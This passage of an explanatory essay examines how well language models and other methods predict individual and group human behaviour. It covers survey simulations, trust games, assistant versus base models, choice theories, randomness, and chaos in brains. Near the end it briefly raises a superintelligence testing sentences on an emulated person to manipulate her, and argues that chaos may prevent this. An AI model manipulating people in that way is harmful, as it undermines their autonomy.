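Park's participants also played games in which they could win money. In the trust game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to send to another, the experimenters triple that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error of Opus's predictions was 0.27 when it had only demographics and 0.29 when it also had the two-hour interview and long survey, so the extra information did not reduce the error. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

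Within each game, the correlation between simulated and real choices averaged 0.11, against 0.44 for the retest and 0.04 with demographics alone. The interviews therefore helped the model a little in predicting which players were more generous, but it gained nothing overall because the amounts it chose were wrong on average. Real players sent 68% of their money in the trust game. Opus sent 50% when it was given no information about the player, and an average of 52% when it had the interview and survey.

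The trained Qwen model reduced the average error to 0.24 by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone. It had learned what people typically do in these games, but not how individuals differ. Making the same prediction for everyone can beat guessing the mean because the median minimises absolute error. If four players send everything and one sends nothing, guessing the mean of 80% gives an average error of 0.32, while guessing the median of 100% gives 0.20.

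What people say is an even less reliable guide when they gain by misleading someone. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used games in which 42 students at a Chinese university played against AI agents. In each round, the student could talk to the agent before both chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each got two points. If the student defected while the agent cooperated, the student got three and the agent got none, so students could gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting. Eight language models predicted each student's choice.

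When a student had stated a decision, the models predicted the choice correctly 73% of the time using only the earlier choices in that game, and 74% of the time when they were also given the conversation before the current choice. Adding the conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% in the 470 cases where students did what they had said, but lowered it from 65% to 17% in the 176 cases where they did not, so the overall figure barely changed.

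The students' statements were useful for predicting their choices, but the models gave too much weight to them. When students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, they followed through 40% of the time. The models put the probability of this at 13% without the conversation and 69% with it. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a list of what each student had said in earlier rounds and done next, and the estimate fell to 40%, matching the observed rate. Adding the earlier conversations without this list had lowered it only to 60%, so the models were failing to connect facts they already had.

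The models also underestimated how much the students' behaviour depended on the agent. Students cooperated in 71% of rounds with an agent instructed to be agreeable, and in 55% with one instructed to be extraverted. The models predicted 65% and 63%. The study is small, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so a leading model might connect the facts without help.

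### Groups and experiments

The forecast of sales to 10,000 buyers was accurate because the buyers decided independently. When one model simulates all 10,000 buyers, their errors are not independent. If the model overestimates how much people like a product, it will do so for nearly every simulated buyer.

In Peng's results, the simulated average missed the real one by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The average of n randomly chosen people typically misses by 1/√n standard deviations, so the simulated average was about as accurate as asking eight people at random. Giving the model 500 answers per person did not improve its estimate of the average.

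The public 2022 General Social Survey matched the new participants' answers more closely than Park's simulated sample did. On a typical question, about 7% of the old survey's answers would have to change to match those of the new participants, compared with 11% for simulations based on interviews and surveys and 24% for those based on demographics alone. When a good survey already covers a question, looking up the result is cheaper and more accurate than simulating a thousand people.

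Language models do better at predicting how a change will affect a group. Experimenters might show one group an argument for a policy, show another group nothing, and compare their support for it. If a model overestimates support equally in both groups, subtracting one average from the other removes the error. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested such predictions on 70 survey experiments. The models mostly got the direction of the effects right, but overestimated their size about twofold. They did worse on large field studies, which is unsurprising because people in a survey experiment react mainly to a text that the model can also read, while people at work or at home react to many other things too.

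Park's five experiments suggest that researchers can't correct a model's exaggerated effects by dividing them all by the same number. Given interviews and surveys, Opus exaggerated the four clear effects by factors of between two and seven. Each effect was measured as the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within each group. Simulated people resemble one another too closely, which makes the spread too small and the effect too large. This accounted for a little over a third of the exaggeration, and the rest came from overly large differences between the groups' averages.

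A researcher who trusted these predictions would recruit far too few people. For the four clear effects, simulations based on interviews implied samples of 3 to 20 people (per group, in most of the experiments), while the real effects required 21 to 145. Predicted and actual effect sizes correlated at 0.92 across the five experiments, but with only five points the plausible range is 0.22 to 0.99.

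Training a model on experiments can correct much of the exaggeration. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced Chiron, a medium-sized Qwen model further trained on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of 63 experiments. Published experiments usually report averages and spreads but not each person's answers, so the researchers built artificial respondents whose answers matched the published figures. They then trained Chiron to reproduce the whole range of those answers.

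On 15 other experiments, Chiron got the direction right for 90% of effects, compared with 79–83% for the other models. Its average error in effect size was 0.22, while the errors of three leading models ranged from 1.25 to 3.90. Chiron also correctly found no significant effect in 14 comparisons, while the other models did so in two to five.

### How many people a model is worth

A company that wants to predict answers to a new question can ask a language model, or it can ask some people the question and train a conventional method on their answers. The economists Gao, Han and Liang compare the two using the "equivalent sample size", the number of people whose data the conventional method would need to predict as accurately as the language model. When they used a long-running survey of American households, this number varied greatly from one economic variable to another.

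Park's classifier predicted 66.9% of GSS answers correctly after training on 100 people's answers to each question, 69.8% after 200, 71.2% after 400 and 72.6% after 841. Opus with the interview was therefore about as accurate as the classifier trained on a little under 200 people, and Opus with the interview and survey matched the classifier trained on roughly 841. In Peng's studies, a conventional method would have needed data from about 180 participants to match the simulated persons' correlation of 0.20.

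A language model's predictions are valuable before anyone has collected data. Opus could answer all of Park's questions for about $2 per person, while each participant received $30 for the second round alone. But once a firm has surveyed several hundred people, decision trees may do just as well, at least if the firm already has as much background information about them as Park had.

A model can have a large equivalent sample size even when people are unpredictable. If everyone answered a question by tossing a coin, a model that gave each answer a 50% probability would do as well as a method trained on a million people, but neither would help tell one person from another.

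### Whether smarter models do better

Park's study shows modest progress on predicting individual answers, although he has said that larger models have stopped getting better at simulating people. When given the interview and survey, GPT-4o got 68.3% of GSS answers right and Opus 5.5 got 72.8%. With demographics alone, they got 56.2% and 60.4%. In a separate comparison on 50 participants that changed only the model, accuracy rose by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, reaching about 70%, compared with 80% for the participants' own retest.

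Opus's advantage over GPT-4o was almost as large when the models were given demographics as when they were given a life story, which suggests that the newer models are not much better at working out what a person's life story implies about them. Part of Opus's advantage may be consistency. Given the same interview and question twice, GPT-4o repeated its answer 79% of the time and Opus 96%. After a statistical correction for inconsistency in both the models' and the participants' answers, the two models were indistinguishable on the GSS. Asking GPT-4o several times and taking its most common answer might therefore have removed much of the difference.

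More thinking didn't improve accuracy either. In a trial on 64 participants, Opus was right 72.4% of the time at both medium effort and its highest effort setting, although it wrote about twelve times as much per prediction at the highest.

Newer models can be worse at predicting groups. When given interviews, GPT-4o exaggerated the effects in Park's experiments by a median factor of 3.3, and Opus by 5.2. In their 15 experiments, Ye and colleagues also found that all three leading models had larger errors than the ordinary Qwen model they used to build Chiron. They blame the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable, which they say rewards the answers most people approve of and so suppresses unusual ones. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and none of these studies varied this training on its own.

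### Too little data or the wrong training

Progress may be slow because models already extract most of the information in the data. Going from demographics to a full interview and survey raised Opus's accuracy by 12 points, about three times the gain from replacing GPT-4o with Opus. The classifier matched Opus even though it used a completely different method, could not process the interviews and had no information about the world beyond the survey. Since such different methods did equally well, the data may be what limits accuracy.

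This can't be the whole explanation, because extra training raised the Qwen model's score with the interview and survey from 69.0% to 75.2%, even though the information about each person stayed the same. A fairly small model therefore found patterns that Opus had missed or misjudged.

Chiron's results also suggest that training helps models predict individuals. Ye and colleagues gave it part of a person's record, such as some answers to a questionnaire, and asked it to predict the rest. Across 29 kinds of record, it was right 50.4% of the time, while the leading models scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. The tests compared Chiron only with other language models, not with guessing the most common answer to each question, so they don't show how much of any model's accuracy came from using information about the individual.

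Specialised training also adds data, because it supplies thousands of other people's answers, and much of the benefit may come from learning how people usually answer particular questions. Chiron led by almost ten points on the kinds of record it had trained on, but on four questionnaires left out of its training for this task, it scored 39.1% against 37.0% for its best rival. Peng and colleagues also tried building their simulated persons on Centaur, a model trained on choices in psychology experiments. They found the results unsatisfactory, but suspected that Centaur's older underlying model might be the cause.

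Training cannot replace information about the person. When Park's team trained the Qwen model in the same way but gave it only demographics, it reached 62.2%, thirteen percentage points below the version with interviews and surveys. A superhuman system could need fewer answers from other people, but it would still need something like an interview with the person.

How much a smarter system could gain in accuracy depends on what it is predicting. On the 52 GSS questions with two possible answers, the trained Qwen model was right 86.1% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 88.4% of the time. Under the assumptions of the retest calculation, the highest possible accuracy for a predictor that knows everything about a person's lasting views is between 88% and 94%, so a smarter system could gain at most about eight points. The possible gain is probably smaller, because some people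 will have remembered their first answers.

Predictions of behaviour in the games have much more room to improve. If a choice consists of a stable tendency plus chance, the retest correlation of 0.44 is the share of the variation that comes from the tendency. Someone who knew every player's tendency exactly would predict their choices with a correlation of √0.44, or about 0.66. The simulated persons reached 0.11. A superhuman system might find clues to generosity in the interviews that Opus overlooked, but the interviews may contain very few. Park and colleagues suggest asking people how they would divide imaginary sums of money, or recording what they do on their computers, since people's accounts of themselves may leave out how they behave when kindness means giving something up.

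## Irrationality and randomness

Irrationality alone does not explain low scores like these, because irrational and inconsistent behaviour can both be very predictable, and only randomness is in itself a barrier to prediction.

Behaviour is irrational if it departs from some standard of good choice. A man who buys the same lottery numbers every Friday because he thinks they are "due" misunderstands probability, but anyone who knows his habit can predict what he will buy next week.

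Behaviour is inconsistent if it varies between occasions that are alike, but it can still be predictable and rational. A woman who alternates between tea and coffee each morning makes different choices in the same café at the same prices, yet anyone who knows yesterday's order can predict today's. Her choices may also be rational, since she may just like variety.

Behaviour is random if nothing about the past or the circumstances helps to predict the next choice. Random behaviour can be perfectly rational. In the game of matching pennies, two players secretly choose left or right. The guesser wins if the choices match, and the chooser wins if they differ. If the chooser goes left 70% of the time, a guesser who notices can win 70% of the rounds by always choosing left. If the chooser goes left half the time, in no pattern, the guesser wins half the rounds whatever he does. The chooser can't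 do better than this against a good opponent, so the most rational way to play this game is also the hardest to predict.

### How a bias helps a predictor

Status quo bias is the tendency to stick with whatever option is already in place. Suppose a firm offers two pension plans, and half the staff choose each when they have to pick one. If the firm instead enrols everybody in plan A and lets them switch, 75% stay in A. A forecaster who knows about the bias will be right 75% of the time, instead of 50%, by guessing A for everyone. He only has to know which plan was the default, whereas to predict employees who chose purely on merit he would have to know about their savings, health and plans for retirement.

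A bias doesn't always make choices easier to predict. If 80% of the staff would have picked plan B, and enrolling everyone in A by default reduces that to 50%, their choices become harder to predict. Even then, a forecaster who knows about the bias will do better than one who still expects 80% to choose B. Careless mistakes that go equally in all directions would give the forecaster no pattern to use.

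Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested 1,648 people for this bias and for framing as they made decisions while talking to a chatbot, and found both. In framing, people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as when the distance to a restaurant is given in miles or in minutes. Before deciding, some participants had to compare musicians whom the chatbot described only by reference to earlier ones, and this mental effort made some of the biases stronger. Language models given the conversation and the person's demographics reproduced the biases and the effect of mental effort, although their accuracy on individual decisions varied by problem. Knowing that someone is under mental strain can therefore help predict their decisions, because the strain can make their mistakes more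 regular.

### How much choice theories capture

Economists have spent decades building theories of choices that involve risk. To measure how much of the predictable part of behaviour a theory captures, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed this ratio:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

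A theory scores 0% if it does no better than the baseline and 100% if it does as well as the available information permits. A lookup table provided the estimate of the lowest achievable error. For each question that many people have answered, the table predicts that the next person will give their average answer. With enough data, no method that uses only the question can have a smaller squared error.

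They applied this to 179 Swiss students who had valued 50 lotteries by naming the smallest certain sum they would take instead of each one. The baseline prediction was each lottery's average payout. Expected utility theory allows that an extra franc may matter less to people as they get richer, but assumes that they weigh probabilities correctly. Cumulative prospect theory also allows that people may misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

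| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory was designed to describe how people depart from the textbook ideal, and it has only four adjustable numbers. It removed 36.43 of the 38.23 points of error that any theory could have removed, so it captured nearly everything about the students' answers that could be predicted from the lotteries alone.

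Most of the error remained, because the table makes the same prediction for every student and students differ. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the table's error on a subset of the data fell to about 55. Some of the apparent noise was therefore stable differences between people.

A high score can also mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a theory can fit artificial data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) describes another refinement, which scores a theory on all the parameter values it allows and how likely each is, not just the best-fitting ones.

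Completeness is also different from accuracy. Fudenberg and colleagues studied people playing unfamiliar games with three options each. In games with one especially attractive option, a model in which players think different numbers of steps ahead was 97% complete. It still predicted the wrong move 28% of the time, compared with 27% for the lookup table. In two harder sets of games, the model was 67% and 68% complete, which left more room for a better theory.

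The Swiss lotteries had only two outcomes each, which may have made prospect theory look more accurate than it is. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as any earlier dataset. They trained neural networks to find the best version of each theory. The network for expected utility theory picked the gamble that most people preferred in 81.4% of pairs, and the network for prospect theory did so in 82.3%. A network with no theory built in reached 84.8%.

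The unconstrained network did better largely because the value people put on a gamble depends on what the other gamble offers, which the two classic theories rule out. Peterson and colleagues then built a theory that people can read, in which the pair of gambles determines how people combine two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities. It scored 84.2%, almost as high as the network's score. Machine learning found a real regularity, but it improved on a twentieth-century theory by only about two and a half percentage points. These scores also measure how well the models predict the majority's choice, which is easier than predicting who will disagree with it.

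### What assistant training does to predictions

Ye and colleagues blamed assistant training for the poor predictions of leading chatbots, but they did not test the effect of that training separately. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested it by comparing base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the assistants developers made from them.

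The Psych-201 dataset contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, participants see letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and judge whether each is a real word. The model reads the instructions and the person's responses so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next response. It scores badly if it assigned a low probability to the response the person gave.

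Base models predicted people better in nearly every comparison, across three families of models that anyone can download. Their average lead was small: 0.11 standard deviations over models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 over models trained to handle images. But it has been growing. In the Qwen family, base models got better at predicting people with each generation, and their lead over the instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

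Overconfidence can't be the whole reason assistants do worse than base models at predicting people. If the only problem were that assistants put nearly all the probability on one answer when real people vary, their most probable answer would still be right as often as the base model's. Binz and colleagues found that it was right less often.

Binz and colleagues suggest that assistant training also pulls models towards correct answers, whereas people often rely on shortcuts and get things wrong. The results only partly support this. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the gap between base models and assistant-trained models was 0.12 in reasoning experiments and 0.06 in economic games, but largest, at 0.18, in language experiments. Many of the language experiments ask for judgements about words, where a pull towards correct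 reasoning seems less relevant. For these, Binz and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that base models are models of human language and further training trains them for a different purpose.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. If assistants lean towards what people ought to do, they should predict well wherever people roughly behave that way. The researchers compared 120 pairs of models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But assistants won about four times as often as base models in games played only once, and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. In the one-off games, the assistants' predictions were also closer to the game-theoretic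 solution, which matched people's choices fairly well.

This is good evidence for a pull towards recommended behaviour, but base models may also be better than assistants at continuing a particular person's pattern, whether or not that pattern is a mistake. Assistants also did better in the first round of the longer games, and base models overtook them as the history of play built up. In Psych-201, too, the models were given the person's earlier behaviour. Neither study separates these two explanations.

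When Binz and colleagues added facts about the person, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, predictions hardly changed. This may be because the predictions already drew on the person's earlier responses.

Whatever the cause, the loss is avoidable. In experiments that were new to it, Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, still predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

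### Shannon's mind-reading machine

People who want to be unpredictable have to produce randomness on purpose, and they do this badly. Fudenberg and colleagues asked online workers to imitate eight tosses of a fair coin and told them they would be paid only if a program could not easily recognise their strings as human. In the 21,975 strings the researchers kept, people still tended to follow heads with tails and tails with heads.

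The patterns were real but weak. A forecast of 50% for every toss has a squared error of 0.25, while the best forecasts of the eighth toss from the first seven had an error of 0.2441. If the true chance of heads is p, the lowest possible error is p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)². The improvement of 0.0059 therefore means that the chance of heads was typically about eight percentage points away from 50%, since 0.077² ≈ 0.0059. Someone using these forecasts to guess the eighth toss would have been right less than 60% of the time. The better of two existing theories of how people misjudge randomness captured only 14% of this improvement.

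Longer sequences from a single person give a predictor more to learn from. In the 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a machine at Bell Labs that played matching pennies against people. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes his description of it. The machine kept track of three facts: whether the player won the round before last, whether she then repeated her choice or switched, and whether she won the last round. For each of the eight possible combinations, it stored what the player did next the last two times that combination occurred. If she did the same thing both times, it predicted she would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

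Suppose a player tends to repeat a choice that wins and to switch after a loss:

| Round | She chooses | The machine guesses | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right, at random | player |
| 2 | left | left, at random | machine |
| 3 | right | left, at random | player |
| 4 | right | right, at random | machine |
| 5 | left | right, at random | player |
| 6 | left | left, at random | machine |
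| 7 | right | right, from memory | machine |

After round 2 she has won, repeated her choice and lost. She switches to the right in round 3, and the machine stores the switch. The same situation arises after round 4, and she switches again. When it arises a third time, after round 6, the machine has two switches on record, so it predicts another and correctly guesses that she will choose right. Her reactions to winning and losing have made her predictable, though she may think she is choosing freely each time.

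Shannon's machine used only 16 bits of memory, storing two responses for each of eight situations. It "beat all comers", according to a book review in the South China Morning Post, though no exact win rate against people seems to survive. It was a simplified version of a machine built by his colleague David Hagelbarger, which kept a running count for each situation of whether repeating or switching would have won, and often mixed in some randomness. When the two machines played each other for several thousand games, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45.

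Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both machines in software and got nearly the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 rounds. They then wrote a program that searches the game for the longest earlier stretch matching the latest rounds, and predicts that the opponent will repeat the move that followed it. Over 200 rounds it beat Shannon's machine by an average of 113.7 to 86.3. It usually beat people too, but they had too few of those games to report a score.

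In Pearce's *Aaronson Oracle*, a modern version that runs in a web browser, visitors press the left and right arrow keys as randomly and as fast as they can. The program checks which key has more often followed the same sequence as their last four presses, and predicts that key. Pearce says it is typically right about 70% of the time. That is much better than anyone could have done on the coin-toss strings, perhaps because the program learns one person's habits over many presses and that person has no time to think.

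People can learn to behave more randomly. In a 1986 experiment, the psychologist Allen Neuringer asked students to produce random sequences of two digits on a keyboard. At first their sequences were clearly not random. He then gave them repeated feedback on several statistical measures of randomness, and with practice their sequences became indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on those measures. This undermines the idea that human choices always contain an obvious pattern. The sequences may still not have been truly random, because they could have contained patterns that Neuringer's measures did not cover. A superhuman system would probably find some of these patterns if they existed.

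### Leaving the choice to a coin

A person who can't choose randomly can use a randomising device. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven applied this to people who care more about surprising a predictor than about which option they get. If such a person has n options and lets the device pick one, the predictor's chance of being right falls to 1/n.

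To prove this, suppose the predictor names the first option with probability g₁, the second with probability g₂, and so on. The device picks each of the n options with probability 1/n, whatever the predictor has said. The chance that they agree is g₁/n + g₂/n + … + gₙ/n, which equals 1/n because the g's add up to 1. This result doesn't depend on the predictor's intelligence, so any predictor will be right half the time about a fair coin and one time in six about a fair die.

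The proof assumes that the predictor has no information about the result. Scriven accepted that dice are predictable in principle, because their motion follows from how someone throws them, so he suggested a device based on quantum events. He took these to be unpredictable even in principle, according to the best-supported view of quantum theory. He also thought that people could easily invent a mental or physical procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel. Shannon's machine is a reason to doubt that a mental procedure would be that unpredictable. A physical procedure can fail too. If Nadia decides about her job by the last digit of a bus ticket, a system with access to the bus company's records may already have that digit.

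She also has to obey the device. Suppose she tosses a coin, with heads for accepting the job and tails for refusing it. People in her position always accept on heads, but on tails four out of five realise that they want the job and take it anyway. A system that always predicts "accept" will therefore be right 50% + 40% = 90% of the time, without any information about the coin.

If she does obey, this one choice becomes unpredictable, but it no longer depends on reasons such as her mother's illness or how much she wants the job. If accepting would be better for her, a fair coin gives her the worse option half the time. She can use a weighted device that picks the better option 90% of the time, but a predictor who knows which option that is will then also be right 90% of the time. With two options, her chance of getting the better one equals the predictor's chance of being right, so lowering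 one lowers the other.

Choosing at random does no harm in matching pennies, because heads and tails are equally good apart from what the opponent guesses. It also does little harm when two options are about equally good, as Nadia's oldest friend thinks hers are. For most decisions it does much more harm. If a man rolled a die every morning to decide whether to go to work, his choice on any given day would be hard to predict, but a system could easily predict that he would soon lose his job.

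Even a perfect randomiser makes only the result of the toss unpredictable. A system may still be able to predict that Nadia will use a coin and what she will do after either result. If thousands of people in her position tossed coins and acted on the results, it could also forecast how many would accept, just as the seller could forecast total sales.

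## Determinism, chaos and exact prediction

Nadia's coin toss is predictable in principle, like a throw of dice. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace thought the same was true of everything in the universe. In 1814 he imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse it all. For such a mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Heninger and Johnson (2023) quote him in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay on what even an unlimited intellect could not do.

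Applied to Nadia, the argument has three premises:

1. Her physical state and surroundings, together with the laws of nature, fix what she does next.
2. A powerful enough mind could find out that state and those laws.
3. It could calculate the consequences before she acts.

If all three are true, this mind can predict exactly what she will do. It uses her full physical state and the laws that govern it to derive the one action that will occur. It would not need to know what a job or a mother is to predict that she will refuse the job.

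### Objections to each premise

Quantum physics casts doubt on the first premise. The standard theory gives only probabilities for some events, such as when a radioactive atom will decay. Hidden facts might still settle these events in advance, and in the 1960s the physicist John Bell found a way to test that. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) explains the idea with a game. Two players who can't communicate each receive a 0 or 1 at random and must answer with a 0 or 1. They win by giving different answers if both received a 1, and the same answer otherwise.

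Whatever plan the players make beforehand, they win at most 75% of the time. If they share a pair of entangled particles and base their answers on measurements of them, they can win about 85% of the time. If the measurement results were already fixed, the particles would be equivalent to a plan made beforehand, and the players could not beat 75%. Since the 1980s, experiments have shown with increasing certainty that real particles break limits of this kind. So unless the particles influence each other faster than light, nothing fixed the results before the measurement.

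Some physicists keep determinism anyway. Bohmian mechanics, for example, puts all the randomness into the starting conditions of the universe. But it makes the same forecasts as standard quantum mechanics, so a predictor gains nothing from it. Aaronson compares such views to the belief that God owns an encyclopedia of all future events, which nobody else can read. Nobody could disprove that belief or use it to predict anything.

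Quantum chance may also have little effect on what people do. Engineers build computers so that the jostling of a few atoms doesn't turn a 0 into a 1, and a computer that runs the same program from the same starting state gives the same result. If brains were as robust, the first premise would be close enough to true about Nadia, even though it would be false about atoms.

The third premise is the hardest to dispute in principle. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, lists estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. They range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations per second, mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulation needs. But even the top figure is finite, and Aaronson points out that a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the person it predicts. A separate difficulty is that Nadia may act differently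 if she learns of the forecast.

That leaves the second premise. The physicist Niels Bohr suggested in 1932 that anyone who tried to establish what each atom in an animal was doing would kill it. A gentler examination would give only approximate knowledge. Approximate knowledge is enough to predict eclipses centuries ahead, so the objection holds only if something, possibly chaos, makes it insufficient for predicting people.

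### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Chaos is a property of deterministic models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Chaotic models follow precise rules, but a tiny change in the starting conditions can lead to a very different outcome. Physics Today gives the most famous example, a three-equation model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz built in 1963. Chaos therefore doesn't contradict the first premise, but it means that a predictor who knows the starting state almost exactly may still know almost nothing about the outcome.

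Suppose a forecaster's measurements are off by a small amount δ. In a chaotic system this error grows exponentially, so after time t it is about δe^(λt), where λ measures how fast the system amplifies errors. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ that the forecaster cannot tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

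The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, better measurement extends it very little. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, Lyapunov times to the horizon, and making it a million times smaller adds 13.8. If the Lyapunov time is a day, a thousandfold improvement in every instrument extends the forecast by about a week. A superhuman system that designed better instruments or found better equations would extend the horizon just as slowly.

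Heninger and Johnson give the weather as an example. Simulations of the atmosphere have steadily improved at forecasting a few days ahead, but after about ten days they do worse than looking up the usual weather for that place and time of year.

Heninger (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, works out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks with a radius R of 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps L of at least 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. A bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

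2L × d/R = (2 × 5/2) × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. An error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, since 5^12 is about 244 million. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

The horizon formula gives the same answer. Here λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, so a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces. A camera a million times more accurate, which could locate the ball to within the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces to the forecast.

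The uncertainty principle of quantum physics would allow someone to locate something as heavy as a pinball far more precisely than this, although Heninger says it wouldn't. His conclusion hardly depends on that mistake, because another millionfold improvement in precision would again add fewer than nine bounces.

### The argument about brains

Heninger and Johnson think something similar is true of people. Neurons and networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with a Lyapunov time they put at typically less than a second. They conclude that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching it within about a second. Nobody could then make a lasting emulation of a particular person, meaning a simulation detailed enough to keep doing what her brain does. A superintelligence could not test thousands of sentences on a simulated Nadia and pick the one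 that works, so people would be harder to "hack" than some have feared.

For atomic uncertainty to change what Nadia does, it has to grow at every level, from molecules to neurons to the whole brain. A single level that stayed stable despite small disturbances would stop that growth, as the 0s and 1s in a computer do. If whether her neurons fire did not depend on the exact motion of molecules, a predictor could ignore that motion.

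AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence and describes the answer as "less clear than we had hoped". In one example, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in connected neurons from a guinea pig's brain. In another, when a light flashes slowly, the retinas of salamanders and people respond to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, every other response differs; above 12, the pattern repeats only every four flashes; and above 15, the response becomes chaotic.

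Other examples count against the argument as much as for it. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is chaotic most of the time. When a rabbit meets a smell it has learned, the activity becomes regular, with a different rhythm for each smell. If human brains work like this, they may be least chaotic when responding to something familiar, which people do for much of their lives.

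There is little evidence about chaos in the whole human brain. Researchers record its activity with electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up millions of neurons at once, and they disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Chaos is clear only during epileptic seizures, when the uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. This is the only figure for the whole brain, and it comes from a state in which brain activity is unusually simple and the patient usually can't weigh a decision.

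Even if a healthy brain amplified errors at the rate seen in seizures, an emulation would not fail within a second, because how long it stays accurate depends on the precision of the first measurement as well as the Lyapunov time. An error of one part in a million has to double 20 times before it is about as large as the quantity being measured, which takes 6 to 10 seconds at that rate. At the guinea pig's rate, it takes less than a quarter of a second.

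The larger conclusion still holds after this correction. At the seizure rate, an error in the starting state would double about 200,000 times in a day. Forecasting a brain's exact state one day ahead would therefore require measuring its starting state to about 60,000 decimal places, which no instrument will ever do.

Newer work hasn't settled how chaotic a healthy brain is. The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2024) describes experiments in which researchers disturb a single neuron and see how quickly the effect spreads, but reports that the question is still debated. *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons* (2025) analysed recordings from more than 1,800 neurons in people doing a memory task and found signs of deterministic chaos. This strengthens the case that human neurons can be chaotic during ordinary mental activity, but it doesn't show that the chaos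 changes what anyone remembers or does.

RIKEN also describes a reason to think that chaos among neurons often doesn't make the brain's overall output unpredictable. Two researchers built a chaotic network of simulated neurons that estimates where an object is. Which neuron fires at any one moment is irregular, but over time each neuron fires as often as it should, given the probability that the object is in its direction, so the network's estimate is stable.

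### Three acts and three replies

Whether chaos in the brain limits predictions of behaviour depends on the behaviour. Suppose Nadia leaves for the office at eight on Monday, as she does every working day. Over the following week she decides about the job. On Friday she runs for a train and jumps in through one of two equally close doors.

One reply to Heninger and Johnson is that behaviour often depends on coarse features of the brain that chaos does not affect. Nadia is likely to go to work on Monday whatever her neurons are doing on Sunday night, because her alarm will ring, her colleagues will expect her and she will want to be paid. Habits also correct small deviations that chaos would amplify. If she dawdles over breakfast, for example, she will walk faster to arrive on time.

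Survey answers are similarly stable. Participants in Park's study gave the same answer to about 80% of questions after two weeks. At the rate seen in seizures, an error would have doubled about three million times in that time. Some of the agreement is due to memory and some to luck, but memory also lasted despite the chaos.

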